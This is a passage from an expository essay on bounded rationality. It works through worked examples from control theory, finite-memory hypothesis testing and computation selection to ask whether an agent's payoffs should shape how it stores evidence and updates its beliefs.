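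For agent A, the natural loss is 10 for an error about X plus 1 for an error about Y. Holding the loss to zero takes 2 bits. Accepting a loss of 5.5 takes none, since that is what A expects to lose by guessing. To see what happens in between, let $p$ be the probability that A remembers X wrongly and $q$ the same for Y. Remembering a fair bit with an error rate of $p$ takes $1 - h(p)$ bits, where

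$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

With one bit of memory for the pair, A should therefore minimise $10p + q$ subject to $h(p) + h(q) = 1$. Its lowest possible expected loss is 0.43, with error rates of about 0.5% for X and 37% for Y. For B the error rates are reversed. An agent that lost 5.5 for an error about either bit should accept an error rate of 11% for each.

An agent can reach these error rates only by storing many pairs together, using an average of one bit per pair. With a single pair and a single bit, A cannot get its expected loss below 0.5, which is its expected loss from keeping X. A rate-distortion function therefore sets a limit on how well memory can perform, and an agent may not be able to reach that limit.

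The calculation needs a probability for each possible $s$ and a loss for each combination of $s$ and $z$. Evidence can supply the probabilities, but the losses come from the agent's aims. A, B and the agent with equal stakes all use one bit per pair and have the same probabilities, so they remember different things only because their $d$ differs. If an agent had no interest in Y, one bit would be enough for zero loss.

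Arumugam and colleagues describe research that also applies the idea directly to action. In this research, an agent's policy is a channel from situations to actions, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those that transmit at most $R$ bits. When $R$ is very small, the best policies look more random and distinguish less between situations. As $R$ grows, they approach the policy that an unlimited agent would choose. Similar loss functions exist for compressing an agent's whole world model.

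### Sending a controller only part of the picture

According to *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025), the data the controller has when it must act mainly determines whether an engineer can rely on the separation principle and so ignore costs when designing the estimator. Limits on communication and on memory both change that data, but they have different effects.

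Tanaka, Mohajerin Esfahani and Mitter (2015), in *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information*, studied how little information must flow from a system's state to its controller to keep the total control cost below a given level. The setting is again linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, and the problem resembles finding a rate-distortion function, with control cost as the loss.

Their solution has three steps.

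1. Compute the controller from the cost weights in the standard way, as if the state were visible. The same calculation gives a matrix $\Theta$, which measures how much each kind of estimation error adds to the cost of control.
2. Choose the covariance $P$ of the estimation errors. It must keep the added cost, $\operatorname{tr}(\Theta P)$, within the allowance while using as few bits as possible. Then design a "virtual sensor" that produces these errors by passing on only certain combinations of the state variables, with a chosen amount of noise added.
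3. Run an ordinary Kalman filter on the output of the virtual sensor.

Suppose the plant robot controls temperature and humidity in the greenhouse. Both drift independently with disturbances of variance 1, and the robot can correct each. It reads both exactly but can send only two bits per step to its estimator. For this system, the entries of $\Theta$ are the penalty weights on squared deviations in temperature and humidity. Keeping the estimator's error variance at $P$ for either one takes $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + 1/P)$ bits per step.

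If the two weights are equal, each quantity gets one bit, and both error variances are 1/3. If the weight on temperature is ten times the weight on humidity, the best division is about 1.47 bits for temperature and 0.53 for humidity, with error variances of 0.15 and 0.91. These figures swap if humidity has ten times the weight of temperature instead.

The weights also change the Kalman filter's gain, which is the fraction of the way it moves its prediction towards a new reading. With equal weights, the gain is 75% for both quantities. With the unequal weights, it is about 87% for temperature and 52% for humidity. When communication was unlimited, changing the weights did not affect the gain.

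The cost weights therefore affect the estimator through its virtual sensor, by changing which combinations of variables it measures and how precisely. The error covariance and the Kalman gain depend on the sensor, so they depend on the weights too. The filter's formula and the controller's rule for acting on an estimate stay the same. Given the same virtual sensor and the same readings, two robots with different weights would form the same estimate after allowing for their own actions. This is why Tanaka and colleagues can still describe their design as a kind of separation, now between sensor, filter and controller. *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (2016) similarly keeps estimation, compression and control separate.

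Their numerical example has four state variables. If the allowed cost is 33, the controller needs 6.133 bits per step and the virtual sensor passes on three combinations of the variables. Raising the allowed cost to 40 reduces this to 3.266 bits and two combinations, and raising it to 80 reduces it to 1.602 bits and one combination. Below 1.169 bits, no controller can keep the system stable. The example holds the cost weights fixed, so it shows how the number of things worth measuring depends on the allowed cost. The bit counts are lower limits, and a practical code may need up to one bit more, plus about 0.75 bits for each combination it sends.

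These results extend the two-bit example to continuous quantities and repeated decisions, and they also support the selection claim. Payoffs affect what information reaches the estimator, but the estimator still updates by Bayes' rule.

### When the memory itself is limited

In this design, the estimator stores its running estimate with unlimited precision. *Minimum-Information LQG Control* (2016) finds that estimation and control can remain separate when sensing is limited, if memory is unlimited. In the more general case, the calculation of what the agent will believe runs forwards in time, the calculation of what it should do runs backwards from the consequences, and each depends on the other.

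Fox (2016), in *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describes a trap that this coupling creates. An agent cannot use information that it doesn't attend to, and it has no reason to attend to information that it doesn't use. Agent A is in this trap if it stores Y and tomorrow always guesses 0 for X and the stored bit for Y. It then earns 6, and changing only what it stores or only how it guesses would not earn it more. It can reach 10.5 only by changing both together.

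Tottori and Kobayashi (2022), in *Memory-Limited Partially Observable Stochastic Control and its Mean-Field Control Approach*, worked out what this coupling does to linear-quadratic-Gaussian control. In their model, the memory $z_t$ changes according to

$$dz_t = v_t\,dt + \kappa_t\,dy_t + \eta_t\,d\xi_t.$$

Here $dy_t$ is the new observation and $\kappa_t$ is its weight in the memory. The agent chooses the adjustment $v_t$ based on its current memory, and the last term is random noise in the memory. The agent's objective penalizes deviations in the state, actions and adjustments, with weights $Q$, $R$ and $M$ respectively.

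If the memory has no noise and adjusting it isn't penalized, the best memory is the Kalman filter, and the cost weights affect it only through the actions whose effects the filter must account for. This is no longer true when the memory is noisy and adjustments are penalized. Engineers normally compute the best control from the cost weights by solving a Riccati equation backwards from the final moment. Tottori and Kobayashi's version of the equation adds a term that depends on how well the memory tracks the state. Because the tracking also depends on the controls, their method has to alternate between a forward calculation and a backward one until the two agree.

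In this model, the adjustment $v_t$ is the part of the estimator that depends directly on the cost weights. Tottori and Kobayashi fix $\kappa_t$ in advance for simplicity, so their result does not show how the best weight on new observations would vary with the costs. It still goes further than the results on limited communication, because $v_t$ is part of the rule that updates the memory. Some of this dependence is unsurprising, because once the model penalizes adjusting a memory, the agent has to weigh that penalty against its other costs, just as it would with any penalized observation.

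They also simulated an unstable system with one state variable and one memory variable. When the agent used the gains from the ordinary Riccati equation, which do not adjust the memory, the state and the memory became unstable and the total cost grew without limit. With the gains from the modified equation, both remained stable.

Separation can also fail for reasons other than limited memory. *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* (2025) proves that it fails when the readings depend on the product of the state and the control input, because the agent's actions then affect how accurately it can estimate the state.

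Sometimes the best policy is to remember nothing. Tottori and Kobayashi (2024), in *Theory for Optimal Estimation and Control under Resource Limitations*, modelled a cell that estimates the changing concentration of a chemical from noisy receptors. It can store past readings in a chemical memory, but the memory is noisy and takes energy to operate. The cell minimises the long-run average of

$$Q(x_t - \hat{x}_t)^2 + M v_t^2,$$

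where $x_t$ is the true concentration, $\hat{x}_t$ the cell's estimate and $v_t$ its adjustment to the memory. $Q$ is the weight on errors and $M$ the weight on energy.

An ideal Bayesian estimator uses past observations whatever the values of $Q$ and $M$, but the cell should use them only if errors matter enough compared with energy. As $Q$ rises, the best strategy jumps from ignoring the past to relying on memory. Raising $M$ makes it jump back. Noise also affects the best strategy, sometimes unexpectedly. If memory is very noisy, it becomes worth using as the receptors get less reliable, then becomes useless again as their reliability falls further.

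A cell cannot solve the equations that determine its best strategy, but Tottori and Kobayashi point out that evolution could already have produced that strategy. Whichever strategy is best, the cell's estimate is the expected concentration given its current reading and its memory. The weights on errors and energy determine how much the memory contains about the past, and the cell interprets that memory by the ordinary rules of probability.

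## How should an agent update when it cannot keep its evidence?

In most of the designs described so far, payoffs affect what reaches the agent's memory, and the agent then interprets that memory by Bayes' rule. The updating claim concerns the rule that moves the agent from one memory state to the next when evidence arrives. A good test case is an agent that tracks a single question, so it has no topics to choose between, and that has too few memory states to store a running credence.

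Computer scientists call such an agent a finite automaton. It has a fixed list of memory states, an update rule and an action for each state. The rule may involve chance, so that the agent responds to a given observation only some of the time.

### One question and two memory states

Suppose a coin is biased towards either heads (hypothesis H) or tails (hypothesis T), with equal probability, and lands on its favoured side 70% of the time. The agent watches one toss after another and will have to act on one of the hypotheses at some distant moment that it cannot predict. Its memory has two states, H and T, and it will act on whichever hypothesis matches its state at that moment.

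If the agent is in the T state and sees heads, it always moves to the H state. If it is in the H state and sees tails, it moves to the T state only with probability $r$. In the long run it must make as many moves in one direction as in the other, which determines how much of its time it spends in the wrong state:

$$\text{error under H} = \frac{0.3r}{0.7 + 0.3r}, \qquad \text{error under T} = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7r}.$$

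At $r = 1$ the agent remembers only the last toss, and it is wrong 30% of the time under either hypothesis. Lowering $r$ makes errors under H rarer and errors under T more common. If the two errors are equally bad, $r = 1$ is best.

Now suppose that an error under T costs 1 and an error under H costs $L$. Setting the derivative of the expected cost to zero gives

$$r = \frac{0.7 - 0.3\sqrt{L}}{0.7\sqrt{L} - 0.3}.$$

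For $L = 3$, the best $r$ is about 0.2. The agent is then wrong about 8% of the time under H and 68% under T, for an expected loss of 0.46, compared with 0.60 at $r = 1$. It is slow to leave the H state but not to return to it. If it starts in the H state, it has a 64% chance of still being there after two tails in a row. Once $L$ exceeds 49/9, or about 5.4, the best $r$ is 0, so the agent should ignore tails and always act on H.

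Value-free updating still does slightly worse if the agent keeps $r = 1$ and lets the stakes affect only its actions. With $r = 1$, its credence in H is 0.3 when it is in the T state. Acting on T then has an expected loss of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, and acting on H has an expected loss of 0.7, so it should act on H in both states. Its average loss is then 0.50, which is better than 0.60 but worse than the 0.46 from value-guided updating. The gap is widest when $L$ is 7/3, where the two losses are 0.50 and 0.43.

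An agent that knows its own rule can still use Bayes' rule to update on which memory state it is in. At $r = 1$, its credence in H is 0.70 in the H state and 0.30 in the T state; at $r = 0.2$, these fall to 0.57 and 0.20. Both pairs are correct given the information in the memory state. For any $r$ above zero, the odds on H in the H state are 49/9 times the odds in the T state. The memory limit therefore fixes the ratio between the two odds, and the payoffs determine the credences given that ratio.

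So the claim that values should guide updating is true of this agent. Two agents that watch the same tosses and each have only two memory states should update differently if their stakes differ (whether that is wishful thinking is a separate question). An agent with unlimited memory could count the heads and become as sure of the truth as it liked, whatever its stakes.

### The limit on accuracy

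Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, worked out how low an agent's long-run probability of error can be for any number of memory states $m$. Their agent has prior probabilities $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ for two hypotheses, sees a long series of independent observations and follows an update rule that never changes.

The answer depends on how strongly a single observation can favour each hypothesis. Heads is 7/3 times as likely under H as under T, and tails is 3/7 times as likely. Dividing the larger ratio by the smaller gives $\gamma = 49/9$. The lowest achievable error is

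$$P^* = \frac{2\sqrt{\pi_0 \pi_1 \gamma^{m-1}} - 1}{\gamma^{m-1} - 1},$$

provided that $\gamma^{m-1}$ is at least as large as the prior odds in favour of the likelier hypothesis. With equal priors, the coin-watcher's lowest error is 30% with two states, 15.5% with three and 3.3% with five. It never reaches zero while $m$ is finite. Four states would be enough for that if the rule could change with time, but to follow such a rule an agent needs a clock, and a clock that runs for ever needs unlimited memory.

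To approach the limit, an agent can use what *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (2026) calls a "saturable counter". The memory states form a row. The agent moves up one place when it sees the observation that most favours one hypothesis, moves down one place when it sees the observation that most favours the other, and ignores all other observations. At either end, it moves back inwards only with a small probability $\delta$. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023), a survey, explains that this makes the agent spend more time at the ends, where it is less likely to be wrong.

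With three states, a counter that always moves is wrong about the coin 24.7% of the time. Reducing $\delta$ brings this error arbitrarily close to 15.5%. But at $\delta = 0$, an agent that starts in the middle never changes its answer after the first toss, and its error jumps to 30%. There is therefore no best rule, because rules can get ever closer to the 15.5% limit without reaching it.

Hellman and Cover counted all errors equally, but their formula also covers unequal payoffs. Tripling the loss from missing H changes the best rule exactly as tripling the prior odds of H would. Setting the priors to 0.75 and 0.25 and rescaling gives the 0.46 from the two-state example. An observer who saw only the agent's update rule could not tell whether the agent thought H more likely or considered missing it worse.

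Minimizing the larger of two error rates treats both errors as equally bad, so an agent that uses this criterion to avoid choosing priors and payoffs is still making an assumption about payoffs. *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* gives the limit for this criterion, which is the same as the limit for equal priors.

These rules depend heavily on randomness. In the two-state example with $L = 3$, no rule without randomness achieves a cost below 0.50, so an agent that cannot randomise might as well ignore the coin. *On Memory Saved by Randomization* (Hellman and Cover, 1971) proved that, for any fixed number of states, there are problems in which every non-random rule of that size is hardly better than guessing, while a random rule with two states is almost always right. *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* (Hellman, 1972) found that in any given problem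 a fixed number of extra bits makes up for the lack of randomness. An agent with a large memory therefore loses little if it cannot randomise.

### Stubbornness as a good use of memory

The economist Andrea Wilson applied this model to human biases in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (2003). The agent receives a series of signals about which of two hypotheses is true. Before each signal, the series has a small fixed probability of ending, and if it ends, the agent must choose a hypothesis. It earns 1 for choosing correctly and 0 otherwise.

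When the agent expects a long series of signals, the best rule is again a counter. The agent starts in the middle, moves one place at a time and leaves an end state only rarely, but it must sometimes leave. With five memory states and signals that are right 70% of the time, the best rule makes the correct choice almost 97% of the time. An agent that never left an end state would be correct only about 84% of the time, because it could not recover from an unlucky start.

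In each memory state, the agent has the same credence as someone who remembers a particular set of four signals, such as three heads and one tails. When a new signal moves the agent along the row, its credence changes as if the new signal had replaced an old one of the opposite kind.

Over a short period, an agent following the best rule looks biased towards its first impressions. If a few early signals take it to one end of its range of memory states, it then disregards most of the evidence against its view. Over a very long period, the early signals no longer matter and the latest ones have too much influence. When signals vary in strength, the agent ignores all but the strongest on each side. If one of these two signals is more informative than the other, the agent underreacts to it and overreacts to the weaker one.

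Two agents can also disagree more after seeing the same evidence. Suppose each has four memory states, numbered from 1 (most confident of T) to 4 (most confident of H). One starts in state 2 and the other in state 3, and both see tails, heads, heads. The first moves to state 1 and very probably stays there. The second moves to state 2, back to 3 and then to 4. Each is now more confident of the view it initially favoured. Wilson compares this with a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same studies and most became more convinced of their original positions.

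This pattern is compatible with making the best use of a small memory, but the comparison doesn't show that the students had reached the limits of their memory, and a few studies are not much to remember. Tai-Wei Hu, an economist who has also modelled forgetful decision-makers, notes that the results of Hellman and Cover and of Wilson hold only in the limit, as the series of signals becomes very long.

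With payoffs of 1 and 0, this version of the model cannot show whether stakes alter the rule. Wilson (2014), the published version, allows payoffs to depend on which hypothesis is true. A formula in Wilson's supplement to that paper shows what they do. Let $\beta$ be the prior odds on H multiplied by the ratio of the stakes. For a symmetric case such as the coin, as the expected number of signals grows, the agent's chance of leaving the H end on contrary evidence, divided by its chance of leaving the T end, approaches

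$$\frac{\gamma^{(m-1)/2} - \sqrt{\beta}}{\sqrt{\beta}\,\gamma^{(m-1)/2} - 1}.$$

With two states and $\beta = 3$, this gives the 0.2 found above. The table extends the example to larger memories, where an error under H is still three times as bad as the other error. The second column is for an agent that updates as if the stakes were equal and considers the actual stakes only when it acts.

| Memory states | Expected cost if stakes affect only actions | Lowest possible expected cost | Chance of leaving H end ÷ chance of leaving T end |
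|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.065 | 0.056 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.00084 | 0.58 |

The best updating rule always depends on the stakes. With three or more memory states, adjusting the rule to the stakes reduces the loss by 13% to 16%, but with ten states the loss is already almost zero. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (Leung, 2020) similarly finds that the best way to learn is almost Bayesian when the agent's memory is much larger than the problem. The claim that values should guide updating therefore matters in practice mainly for agents whose memory is small relative to the question they are tracking.

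The best rule also depends on the kind of decision the agent faces, not just the size of the payoffs. *Learning with Bounded Memory in Games* (Monte, 2014) studies an agent with a small memory that repeatedly plays a zero-sum game against a better-informed opponent. In this game, the agent should randomise in the intermediate memory states but not in the extreme ones. *Strategic Learning with Asymmetric Rationality* (2025) uses a similar model for an agent whose evidence comes from a sender with its own interests. The sender cannot fabricate or conceal evidence, but it decides whether to generate any.

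### A question whose answer changes

Because the coin's bias never changes, an agent can safely be slow to revise its belief about it. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) describes an agent in a world that switches between good and bad with a small probability at each step. The agent repeatedly chooses between a safe action that yields 0 and a risky one that yields a gain if the world is good and a loss if it is bad. It receives signals about the world only when it takes the risky action.

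Their automaton takes the safe option in its lowest state and the risky one in all the others. It moves up from the lowest state with a fixed probability, so that it explores. From the other states, it moves up after strong good signals, moves down after strong bad ones, and stays where it is after weaker ones. Its end states should not be hard to leave, because an agent that is slow to notice a change for the worse keeps losing.

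In one simulation, the world changes state with probability 0.001 at each step, the risky action has a payoff of 1 or −1, and there are four signals of different strengths. An agent that always knew the state of the world would average 0.5 per step. The automaton averages more than 0.4 with five states and more than 0.15 with two. Halpern and colleagues also prove that its average payoff approaches the maximum as the automaton's number of states grows, provided that changes in the world become rare enough.

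The habits that are reasonable here differ from Wilson's. The agent mostly repeats what it did before, explores occasionally and relies on a small sample of recent signals. These are also features of the model that best predicted people's choices in a contest organised by the psychologist Ido Erev and colleagues.

Payoffs change this rule when memory is small. For the two-state automaton in the simulation, the best probability of exploring is about 20% per step. If the risky action loses 2 in a bad world instead of 1, the best probability falls to about 6%, and if the loss is 4 or more, the agent should never explore. With very many states, payoffs stop mattering because the automaton only has to drift upwards in a good world and downwards in a bad one, which depends only on the signals.

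Halpern and colleagues also obtain first-impression bias and polarisation without limiting memory. In this version, the agent loses a little utility for each signal it takes in. After enough signals, the expected benefit of another is less than this loss, and the agent ignores the rest. Agents with different starting beliefs may stop at different points and so reach opposite conclusions. Like the costly test in the discussion of Good's theorem, this model supports only the selection claim. The same visible bias can therefore come from a payoff-dependent update rule or from a payoff-dependent decision to stop looking.

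### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

None of these automata records how it reached its present state. For example, the coin-watcher in the H state has no record of the tosses that put it there. Similarly, people often forget the evidence for their beliefs, and philosophers disagree about whether those beliefs are still rational.

*Forget and Forgive*, by Dogramaci, describes Joe, a coffee addict who persuaded himself by wishful thinking that coffee is good for his health and has since forgotten how he came to believe it. If his belief is now rational, it became so only because he forgot its origin. If it is still irrational, he has no way to correct it, because he has no evidence against it and no reason to revise it. Even new evidence may not fully correct it, since his new credence will depend partly on the old one.

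Harman was more lenient. He counted old evidence as clutter too, so he allowed people to keep a belief and forget what supported it. Dogramaci agrees that Joe's belief is now rational, but observes that many philosophers on both sides rely only on a strong intuition. His own practical argument is that people criticise one another's irrational beliefs to make testimony more trustworthy, and criticising Joe now cannot do that because he has lost track of his mistake.

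One proposed defence of trusting old beliefs after forgetting the evidence for them is that most have stood the test of time. Dogramaci objects that any reason for thinking so would rely on memory, which makes the defence circular. The coin-watcher has a better defence. If it knows its update rule and how reliable the tosses are, it can work out, without remembering any tosses, that being in the H state justifies a credence of 0.57. It can also treat a state as weaker evidence if the rule makes that state hard to leave.

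Joe lacks this kind of knowledge, so the automata do not settle his case. But they do suggest that an agent could discard its evidence more safely if it kept a rough description of how it forms beliefs. This description would take little space because it can cover many beliefs at once.

### Which belief to give up first

An agent that stores plain beliefs, without credences, faces another problem when new information contradicts them. Suppose the guard robot believes that the back door is locked, that the door's sensor works, and that a working sensor shows green when the door is locked. If the sensor then shows red, the robot must give up at least one of the three beliefs, but logic doesn't determine which.

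In the 1980s the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed that beliefs differ in entrenchment, and that an agent should give up the less entrenched ones first. Logic limits this order. For example, if one belief implies another, the second must be at least as entrenched, because the agent cannot consistently drop the second and keep the first. Within those limits, Gärdenfors connected a belief's entrenchment with its usefulness in inquiry and in planning action, not simply with its probability.

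Doyle later rebuilt this theory around preferences, so that an agent revises its beliefs by choosing among the sets of beliefs that would remove the contradiction. A robot that fears burglars might first give up the belief that the door is locked, since holding that belief falsely would do it the most harm. In his encyclopedia article, Doyle describes this kind of reasoning as a search for Pareto optimal mental states, where no alternative would satisfy one of the agent's rules better without satisfying another worse. He also suggests that bounded agents may do better with small, conservative adjustments than with the full recalculation that Bayesian updating requires.

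Doyle concludes that if an agent stores its probabilities and preferences in separate pieces, any automatic method of resolving conflicts between the pieces should be expected to misbehave in some situations. He reports results for such agents that resemble Arrow's theorem in economics, which shows that no method of combining voters' rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions.

Entrenchment gives the updating claim less support than the automata do. Gärdenfors's conditions allow an agent to order its beliefs entirely by how reliable each has been, which would make the order value-free. The conditions also don't show how much an agent would gain by considering its payoffs, whereas we can calculate that gain for the coin-watcher.

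### Choosing a rule or choosing each step

The coin-watcher's rule was chosen as a whole, by comparing the long-run costs of different values of $r$. Agents with unlimited resources can choose one step at a time instead. If $V(s)$ is the most an agent can expect to earn from situation $s$ onwards, then

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ u(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') \Big],$$

where $u(s,a)$ is the immediate payoff of action $a$. This is the Bellman equation. It implies that the best policy is the one that takes the best action in every situation.

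King (2025), in *The Bellman equation does not apply to bounded rationality*, argues that a bounded agent's policy must be an algorithm, and that the resources it uses affect how good it is. There may be no feasible policy that always takes the best action. King concludes that we can judge whether a bounded agent's whole policy is rational, but not whether a single action is rational by itself.

King's example uses SHA-3, a function that scrambles data and is very hard to reverse. An agent sees a scrambled string and must guess how many times the letter "e" appears in the original, written in hexadecimal. For one particular string the correct answer is 10, but no practical algorithm would have a reason to give it. King suggests that the best policy is always to answer 32. The example needs two corrections, but neither damages the argument. The figure should be 8, because 512 bits make 128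 hexadecimal digits and one in sixteen will be an "e" on average. A commenter also objected that several originals can produce the same scrambled string, so "the" original is not well defined. King accepted this and suggested using a random one-to-one scrambling instead.

The two-state agent provides a more precise test. Suppose $L = 3$, and the agent is in the H state and sees tails. If its usual rule is to always leave ($r = 1$), its credence in H is now 0.5, and it would do better to stay because errors are worse when H is true. But if it always stayed, being in the H state would be no evidence for H, so its credence in H after seeing tails would be 0.3, and it would do better to leave. Under the best rule, $r \approx 0.2$, staying and leaving are equally good. The agent therefore has no reason at any single step to leave with a probability of 0.2 rather than 0.9, although leaving with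 a probability of 0.9 every time would be a worse rule.

King is therefore right that a bounded agent cannot in general find its best policy by picking the best action at each step. The best action at one step depends on the rule the agent follows at all the others, because that rule determines what its memory states mean. But single steps can still be assessed. Wilson (2003) proves that under the best rule in her model, the agent never gains by departing from the rule at a single step. An agent can use this condition to reject bad rules, such as $r = 1$ in the example. A rule can pass this check without being the best, since no single change gets an agent out of the trap that Fox describes.

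*Dynamic programming and behavioral rules* rescues the equation by modifying it to allow for approximate optimisation, but also proves that every behavioural rule solves infinitely many problems of this kind. Satisfying some modified Bellman equation is therefore no evidence that a rule is good.

Wilson's check relies on the agent having the same chance of stopping at every step and caring equally about early and late payoffs. If the agent discounts later payoffs, or can partly infer how close it is to a fixed deadline, the best overall rule may include a move that the agent would do better to refuse when it is time to make it.

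## How can an agent decide which conclusions are worth working out?

An agent with a perfect memory would still lack the many beliefs it had not derived. The statistician Leonard Savage raised this problem in 1967 with an imagined bet on a remote digit of π. To follow expected utility theory fully, a person would have to compute the digit before betting, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, quotes Savage asking whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking or whether that would "entail paradox".

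### The value of a computation

In the late 1960s James Matheson and I. J. Good separately proposed treating a computation like a costly observation. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later developed the idea for programs that play games. The value of a computation is the expected utility of acting after it, minus the expected utility of acting now, minus its cost:

$$\text{value} = \sum_e P(e)\,\max_a \mu_a(e) \;-\; \max_a \mu_a \;-\; c.$$

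Here $\mu_a$ is the expected utility of act $a$ given the agent's current beliefs, $\mu_a(e)$ is its expected utility if the computation gives the result $e$, and $c$ is the utility the agent loses by running the computation.

Suppose the guard robot and the plant robot have both stored the log of an electronic lock. The log implies whether the back door is unlocked, but a robot loses 0.5 in computing time if it works this out. Both have a credence of 0.2 that the door is unlocked, and a robot loses 1 if it goes to lock it. If the door is unlocked and the robot stays where it is, the guard robot loses 10 to burglars and the plant robot loses 2 to the cold.

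If the guard robot doesn't compute, it should go to the door, because going has a loss of 1 and staying has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2. If it computes first, it goes only when the door is unlocked, which reduces its expected loss by 0.8, to 0.2. Computing itself has a loss of 0.5, so the computation has a value of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If the plant robot doesn't compute, it should stay, with an expected loss of 0.4. Computing would reduce this by 0.2, to 0.2, so the computation has a value of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. Only the guard robot should work out the conclusion, although both robots have the same log and the same credence.

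Higher stakes don't always justify more thought. If burglars would cause the guard robot a loss of 1,000 instead of 10, the computation would still save it only 0.8, because it would go to the door anyway. As with evidence that takes resources to gather, the payoffs affect whether a robot computes but not what it concludes. The example therefore extends only the selection claim, which now covers what an agent derives as well as what it stores.

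The formula uses probabilities that a logically omniscient agent could not have, such as a credence of 0.2 when the log already implies the answer. Good called such provisional estimates dynamic probabilities, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that they cannot obey the standard axioms. Lipman accommodates these probabilities by letting the agent treat logically impossible states as possible until a computation eliminates them. This makes the formula usable but does not ensure that the agent's estimates are accurate.

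### When to stop thinking

An agent usually has to choose among many computations and decide after each whether to do another. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) treats this as a decision problem in which the agent maximises the expected utility of its final choice minus a penalty for each computation. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) applies a similar framework to agents with a fixed computing budget and to searches that may stop only when they have proved their answer. The stakes don't affect when a search of the second kind should stop.

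In a version of an example from Hay and colleagues, an agent can use an old plan that succeeds half the time or a new one whose success rate is equally likely to be one third or two thirds. Success adds 1 to the agent's utility, and each simulation of the new plan subtracts 0.005. The best policy is to keep simulating until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. This takes 3.6 simulations on average and raises net expected utility from 0.5 to 0.532.

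Successes and failures can keep cancelling out, so the number of simulations has no upper limit. In about 0.15% of cases, the agent runs at least 18, at a total cost of 0.09 or more. Knowing the new plan's success rate for certain would have been worth only 0.083 at the start. The agent was still right to continue each time, because it could not recover what it had already spent. Hay and colleagues use the example to show that a rational agent can sometimes spend more on deciding than the decision is worth. This cannot happen on average, since they prove that the expected number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation.

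Russell and Wefald suggested a rule that takes less computation to apply. The agent continues only if it expects to do better by running one more computation and then acting than by acting now, after subtracting a penalty for the computation. In the example, this rule always stops after one simulation. If that simulation succeeds, another success would not change the agent's choice and a failure would only make the plans look equally good, so the agent expects no benefit from a second simulation. The rule achieves 0.523 instead of 0.532. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever this rule continues, the best policy does too, so the rule can err only by stopping too early.

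An agent also can't decide what to work out first by giving each question a fixed score. In another of their examples, a risky option is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, a steadier option is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and a fallback has a known value. Finding out the value of either uncertain option reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2. If the fallback is worth less than 0.4, the agent should investigate the risky option first. If it is worth between 0.4 and 1.35, the agent should start with the steadier one, and if it is worth more, the agent should take it without investigating anything. So two agents with the same uncertainty about the same options may need to investigate them in different orders if their fallbacks have different known values.

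### Judging the whole program

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, object that finding the best computations for each decision is often harder than the decision itself. They also reject the older standard that a program should eventually find the right answer. A chess program can meet that standard and take $10^{50}$ times too long over a move. They propose judging the whole program by how well it does on a given machine. If $L_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, and $V$ is the expected utility of what happens when a program runs in the environments $\mathbf{E}$, then a bounded-optimal program is

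$$\ell^* = \arg\max_{\ell \in L_M} V(\ell, M, \mathbf{E}).$$

Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, points out that a finite machine can run only finitely many programs, so at least one must be the best. The larger coin-watching counters had no best rule, but they would have one on a finite machine, where the chance of leaving an end state can take only finitely many values.

Bounded optimality has no separate standard for beliefs. Russell and Subramanian write that what matters first about an agent is "what it does, not necessarily what it thinks". The program that earns the most utility is bounded-optimal, even if its beliefs are inaccurate or it has nothing recognisable as beliefs. They cite Daniel Dennett's example of a philosophy department choosing a procedure for admitting doctoral students, where the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating.

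The two-state coin-watcher with the best value of $r$ is bounded-optimal in this sense, and its update rule depends on its payoffs. But bounded optimality can't by itself persuade someone who thinks that evidence alone should determine beliefs, because it assumes that everything in the program should be judged by utility. It does define precisely what "best" means in the updating claim.

Russell and Subramanian also describe programs that do nearly as well as possible whatever the deadline. Such a program can run a version designed for one second, then versions designed for two seconds, four seconds and so on, keeping the latest answer. Whenever someone interrupts it, the last version to finish ran for more than a quarter of the elapsed time. On a machine four times as fast, the program therefore does at least about as well as one designed for the actual deadline on the original machine.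 An agent can use it without knowing how urgent its problem is, but the designer still needs to know what counts as a good answer.

### Hypotheses that bid for decisions

A bounded-optimal program may be very hard to find, but *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) sets a standard that an agent can meet by learning. The agent faces an endless series of decisions, each with a finite set of options, and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each choice. It also has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that each recommend an option for every decision and estimate the reward. The paper calls this estimate the hypothesis's promise.

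The agent must satisfy two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis infinitely often predicts a higher reward than the agent estimates, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the total shortfall of rewards below predictions in these tests grows without limit.

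Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an auction can satisfy both conditions. Each hypothesis has an account that limits how much it can bid. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice, pays the amount of reward it promised and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets small allowances that add up to infinity over time, so even one with an empty account eventually gets another test. The average total allowance per round still shrinks to zero.

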